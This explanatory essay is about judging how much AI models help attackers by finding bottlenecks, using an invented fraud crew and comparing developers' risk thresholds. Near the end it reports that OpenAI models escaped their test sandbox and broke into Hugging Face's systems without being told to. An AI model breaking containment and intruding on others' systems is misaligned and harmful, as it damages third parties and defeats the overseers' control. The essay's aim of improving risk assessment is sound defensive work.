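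Even if AI is useless for recruiting money mules, it may be able to hold conversations, and the crew could then switch to persuading victims to send the money themselves, as romance scammers do. With 1,000 conversations and 400 researched targets a week, the crew's total could rise from 60 to as many as 400.

Attackers may be able to pay for extra capacity at a step where AI doesn't help. Suppose a professional launderer will move extra payments for 30% of their value. The crew takes $2,000 from each fraud and can now hold 80 conversations, so 20 extra payments a week would bring it another $28,000 after the fee. When it wrote messages by hand, it had spare capacity to move ten more payments a week and no reason to hire a launderer. AI has made hiring one worthwhile, although it doesn't help move the money.

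Finally, a finding about a step may still be true after the step stops being the bottleneck. If a bank drops a manual check and the crew can move 300 payments a week, conversations become the limit at 80. AI that holds conversations, which used to add nothing, now raises the total from 80 to 300.

When all four conditions hold, the assessor can rule out a rise in the number of frauds this crew completes. She can't rule out richer victims, new crews, or a higher chance that a single attempt succeeds. In the earlier example, the step of getting the money away succeeded 20% of the time. If AI left that rate unchanged but made every other step certain, an attempt's chance of success would still rise from 0.9% to 20%. Low uplift at a hard step therefore only sets a ceiling on the chance of success, and the assessor should state that ceiling.

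A test can also miss uplift because it was too small. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Readers can't see this from "no significant difference", so a conclusion should give the largest gain consistent with the data.

### How developers word their thresholds

AI companies publish thresholds and commit to stronger safeguards once a model crosses them. Each threshold amounts to a conclusion written in advance, and its wording determines what evidence could show that a model has crossed it.

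OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model at the "High" level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. The High level for cyber covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. A whole-pathway test, such as AISI's simulated networks, provides evidence about the first, and a test on real software provides evidence about the second.

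Neither kind of test shows that the step was a bottleneck. OpenAI's wording treats it as one by definition, because a model that automates discovery and exploitation counts as having removed a bottleneck. In Google DeepMind's survey of thirteen famous intrusions, preparing the tools was a bottleneck in nine and exploitation in four. Automating this work would therefore relieve a bottleneck in many attacks but not all, and it would not help a thief who has plenty of passwords but too few money mules. OpenAI also doesn't specify which attacker it means or when a bottleneck must be present to count as "existing". Once criminals routinely use AI for a step, that step may no longer be a bottleneck, and a new model that does it equally well would not remove one.

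In a later post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High as models that can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or that meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. This version is easier to test, but it doesn't mention bottlenecks. The original wording was relevant to risk because it referred to a step where attackers were stuck.

The Critical level covers a model that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out novel attacks when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out this level for its model Astra. That is a reasonable basis for precautions, but it does not show that Astra has either ability, much less that attacks will succeed more often. Anyone who cites the statement should keep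 the words "cannot rule out".

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same month that the company was rewriting the framework. The old levels were still in use in November, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. This is strong evidence about one step, but how far it meets the Critical wording depends on how much people contributed. The effect on victims depends on how fast they receive the repairs.

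Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical level for cyber by outcome instead. A model reaches that level when it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 (April 2026) kept this wording. Anterola and colleagues classify this level as based on outcomes and OpenAI's levels as based on capabilities, and they note that only Google DeepMind specifies a comparison.

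No test of a model can show on its own that it has crossed such a threshold. Expected harm also depends on how many people attack and how much damage each successful attack does, so the company needs a risk model like those of Righetti or Murray and colleagues, with all their uncertainty. In practice, Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations and sets alert thresholds, which should flag a model before it reaches the critical level. It starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines a critical level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause such harm by one of them. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, it also specifies attackers with low to medium resources, but it doesn't specify the attackers for cyber threats.

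When deciding whether to release a model that has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind may instead compare it with other public models, since a release adds little risk if similar models are already available with weak safeguards. If three companies release equally capable models one after another, each model adds the same harm compared with a world without AI, but only the first adds any compared with what is already on the market. The second and third companies can therefore each truthfully conclude that their release makes little difference. Readers should check which comparison a phrase like "low marginal risk" is based on.

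Anthropic has no cyber threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, its policy had postponed setting one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. For chemical and biological weapons, it has two levels. CB-1 covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, a reader's notes on the policy, defines CB-1 more fully as significant help for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make known weapons and use them.

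In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. It also treats the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1.

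A company that says it "treats" a model "as" having CB-1 capabilities is taking a precaution, which it can justify without proof that the model has them. To show that it does, researchers would need a trial in which people with basic training attempt the full sequence. Hong and colleagues tested part of the sequence with models from 2025 and found no clear gain in completion.

The evidence for "not CB-2" is of a different kind. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records how Anthropic reworded the level in 2026. The level used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now the model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it alters what a test has to show. If the model must replace the specialist throughout, it hasn't reached the level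 if it lacks even one indispensable skill. Under the older wording, a large gain at a few steps might have been enough.

So a model can stay below CB-2 and still raise the risk. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 didn't cross the threshold but that, without safeguards, it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A team with money may be able to hire someone with the skill the model lacks, and then that gap no longer limits how much the model's help with the other steps benefits them. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the judgement depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations are probably right for this question, but they are slow to repeat for every new model.

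Anthropic worded its conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5 better, making clear which attackers each claim covered and how sure the company was of it. It said the uplift was limited for attackers who otherwise could not develop such weapons, and that it was uncertain how much the model might speed up those who already have the expertise.

| Threshold | Attacker named | What the model must do | Evidence that could show it |
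|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | None | Automate whole operations, or find and exploit flaws | Whole-pathway test, or test of that step |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | None | Add expected harm at severe scale | Risk model covering attempts, success and damage |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Help significantly with known weapons, including their use | Trial of such people on the full sequence |
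| Anthropic, CB-2 | Expert or well-resourced teams | Stand in for leading specialists throughout | Expert trials across all the skills needed |

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared several developers' cyber thresholds and concluded that many rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with weak links to empirical evidence. Some thresholds are more specific than those in the table. Amazon's concerns a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work, and compares the model with other publicly available research and tools. That wording practically describes the trial needed to test it. But the threshold covers only finding and exploiting flaws, so evaluators would still need to assess the rest of the attack after a positive result.

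### A score that adds

Anthropic also scores attackers, but by a different rule. Guru and colleagues gave each of the 832 banned accounts a score from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed to the harm they sought, and the observed or potential impact. The traditional cybersecurity formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the risk zero.

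They give two cases in which multiplying the factors would mislead them. In the first, an inexperienced user accidentally produces a working attack tool while experimenting. The user's intent is zero, so the product would be zero, although the model has given substantial help towards a potential attack. In the second, someone with clear malicious intent builds working malicious software but has no known victim yet. The impact is zero so far, but this is the kind of person Anthropic wants to catch early.

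Two invented accounts, with each part on a scale from 0 to 1, show the difference:

| Account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, no victim yet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Middling throughout | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.216 |

Addition puts both accounts equally high on the list for review, while multiplication drops the first one from the list. Addition is better for deciding whom to investigate, because information about an account is often missing, and a missing part is not necessarily harmless. An unnecessary review also does much less harm than overlooking someone who is about to attack.

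The same property makes the score unsuitable for estimating risk. In the formula that combines the minimum, sum and product rules, simple addition corresponds to an infinite elasticity of substitution, so a surplus in one part compensates for a complete lack of another. Attackers can't make up for a missing necessary step this way. Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. An account that scores 80 isn't twice as dangerous as one that scores 40, and a rise in the average score doesn't show a rise in successful attacks.

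The score also can't identify the bottleneck. The 54 accounts that used AI to move between machines inside a network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues call this activity the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. But they also list it among the activities with the greatest weight in their scoring, so part of the gap may come from how they built the score. They checked one part of the score for this kind of circularity and found that leaving out technical sophistication hardly changed the ranking of the accounts, but that check doesn't cover the weights on activities.

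### Common errors

Averaging the scores for separate steps is an easy mistake, because test results often come as a table of percentages. The fraud attempt had chances of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 at its four steps, which average 42.5%, but the whole attempt works only 0.9% of the time. Raising research from 0.9 to 1 lifts the average to 45%, and so does raising messages from 0.1 to 0.2. However, the first change raises the whole attempt's chance of success from 0.9% to 1%, while the second raises it from 0.9% to 1.8%.

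Assessors also tend to choose the step that is easiest to test. Software can mark a quiz or check whether a program runs, whereas a laboratory trial takes months. The CSIS paper by Musheno notes that AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. AI has therefore probably improved most at the steps that are easiest to test. An assessor who tests only those steps will find high uplift and learn little about the steps that still hold attackers back. Musheno's paper cites one study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no such gain in finished work.

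Another error is to name a bottleneck without saying which attacker faces it. "Moving money is the bottleneck in payment fraud" is true of the newcomer, and of the crew once it has AI-written messages, but not of the crew before it has them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to specify the attacker and the stages of the attack in their scenarios, and then to look for the points where AI could help most. An assessor who starts with the bottleneck usually has an attacker in mind, but her readers may picture a different one.

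Another mistake is to treat a bottleneck as permanent. The crew's bottleneck moved from messages to payments as soon as the crew got the tool, so a report on the crew could have been out of date before anyone read it. A conclusion should include a date and a statement of what would change it.

### Events that should reopen an assessment

Developers already have some rules about this. Google DeepMind assesses a new model before its first release. It reassesses a later version if the version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. It also takes account of incidents after release. Most of these rules are about changes in the model. A bottleneck can also move while the model stays the same, so an assessor needs a longer list:

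- Automation turns a physical barrier into one of information. If a laboratory service or a robot can do work that used to need practised hands, an attacker needs correct instructions instead of skill, and AI can supply instructions. Earlier findings of high uplift on information then matter much more, although the tests themselves haven't changed.
- Someone starts selling the missing step, as the developers who rented out ransomware did.
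- A weak route overtakes the strong one. The assessor should retest any route that she dismissed as worse than the usual one.
- AI starts to carry work across neighbouring steps without a person in between.
- A safeguard weakens or disappears. A bank may drop a check, or a developer may release a model that anyone can download and strip of its protections.
- A test reaches its limit. An old conclusion of "no significant increase" may then continue only because the test has no room for one.
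- The company rewords its threshold. A finding of "not CB-2" under the old wording and one under the new wording answer different questions, so a reader can't treat them as a trend.
- An attacker, or a model, gets through a step that the assessment treated as a barrier.

The last of these happened in July 2026. According to the CSIS paper, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during an internal cyber test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited this incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards throughout training. The incident also undermines the assumption, made in most per-step assessments, that the attacker is a person who has decided to attack. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so an estimate of how many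 people would attempt an attack could not have covered it.

### Two conclusions about the fraud crew

Here is a conclusion of a common kind, with invented scores, after a test of the message-writing tool:

> The model provides significant uplift for payment fraud. It scored 95% on message writing and averaged 60% across the four steps. But moving money remains the bottleneck, so the overall risk is low.

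It contains most of the errors above. The 60% doesn't correspond to anything that happens in a fraud. The reader can't tell who the attacker is, what "significant" means, or how long money will remain the bottleneck. The last sentence also equates a small rise with a low risk. The crew was stealing $100,000 a week before it had AI, so its thefts would still be large after a small rise.

A better version is longer:

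> This assessment concerns an experienced crew that completes 50 payment frauds a week without AI. With the model, it can write 5,000 usable messages a week instead of 50, but it can move only 60 payments, so it should complete about 60 frauds, a rise of 20%. Weekly losses could triple, from $100,000 to $300,000, if the crew uses the extra replies to choose richer victims and the average take rises from $2,000 to $5,000. A newcomer who can move one payment a week would complete no more frauds than before. The test covered only messages, and the other capacities are estimates. Each payment the crew can move beyond 60 would add one fraud, up to a limit of 80. The forecast assumes that the crew can't find or buy another way to move money. If it could move 300 payments, it would complete 80 frauds a week, or 300 if AI also held its conversations. The assessment should be repeated if the crew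 becomes able to move more payments, if AI becomes able to hold the conversations, if banks change their checks on payments, or after six months.

Readers who disagree with the second version can see which number to dispute, and anyone reading it a year later can check whether it still applies. It is less quotable, though, and a reader in a hurry may prefer the first.

A defender can also use it to decide where to spend money. CSIS recommends preserving "the barriers that still matter" and, in the next sentence, aiming safeguards at the barrier that AI is weakening. For this crew these are different barriers. AI has weakened the messaging barrier, and a spam filter would have to stop more than 98.8% of the 5,000 messages to reduce the number of completed frauds at all. The payment barrier still matters, and halving the number of payments the crew can move, from 60 a week to 30, would halve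 its frauds. Banks should therefore keep their checks on new recipients and their power to reverse transfers, even under pressure to relax them for faster payments.

The next barrier is the conversation stage, where the crew can manage 80 conversations a week. If the crew finds a way around the banks, only that limit keeps it from 300 frauds. Companies can strengthen this barrier now by requiring staff to call a known number before changing any payment details, a rule that works however convincing the message is. The spam filter is still worth keeping because many other crews write their messages by hand, and halving the messages that get through would halve those crews' frauds.
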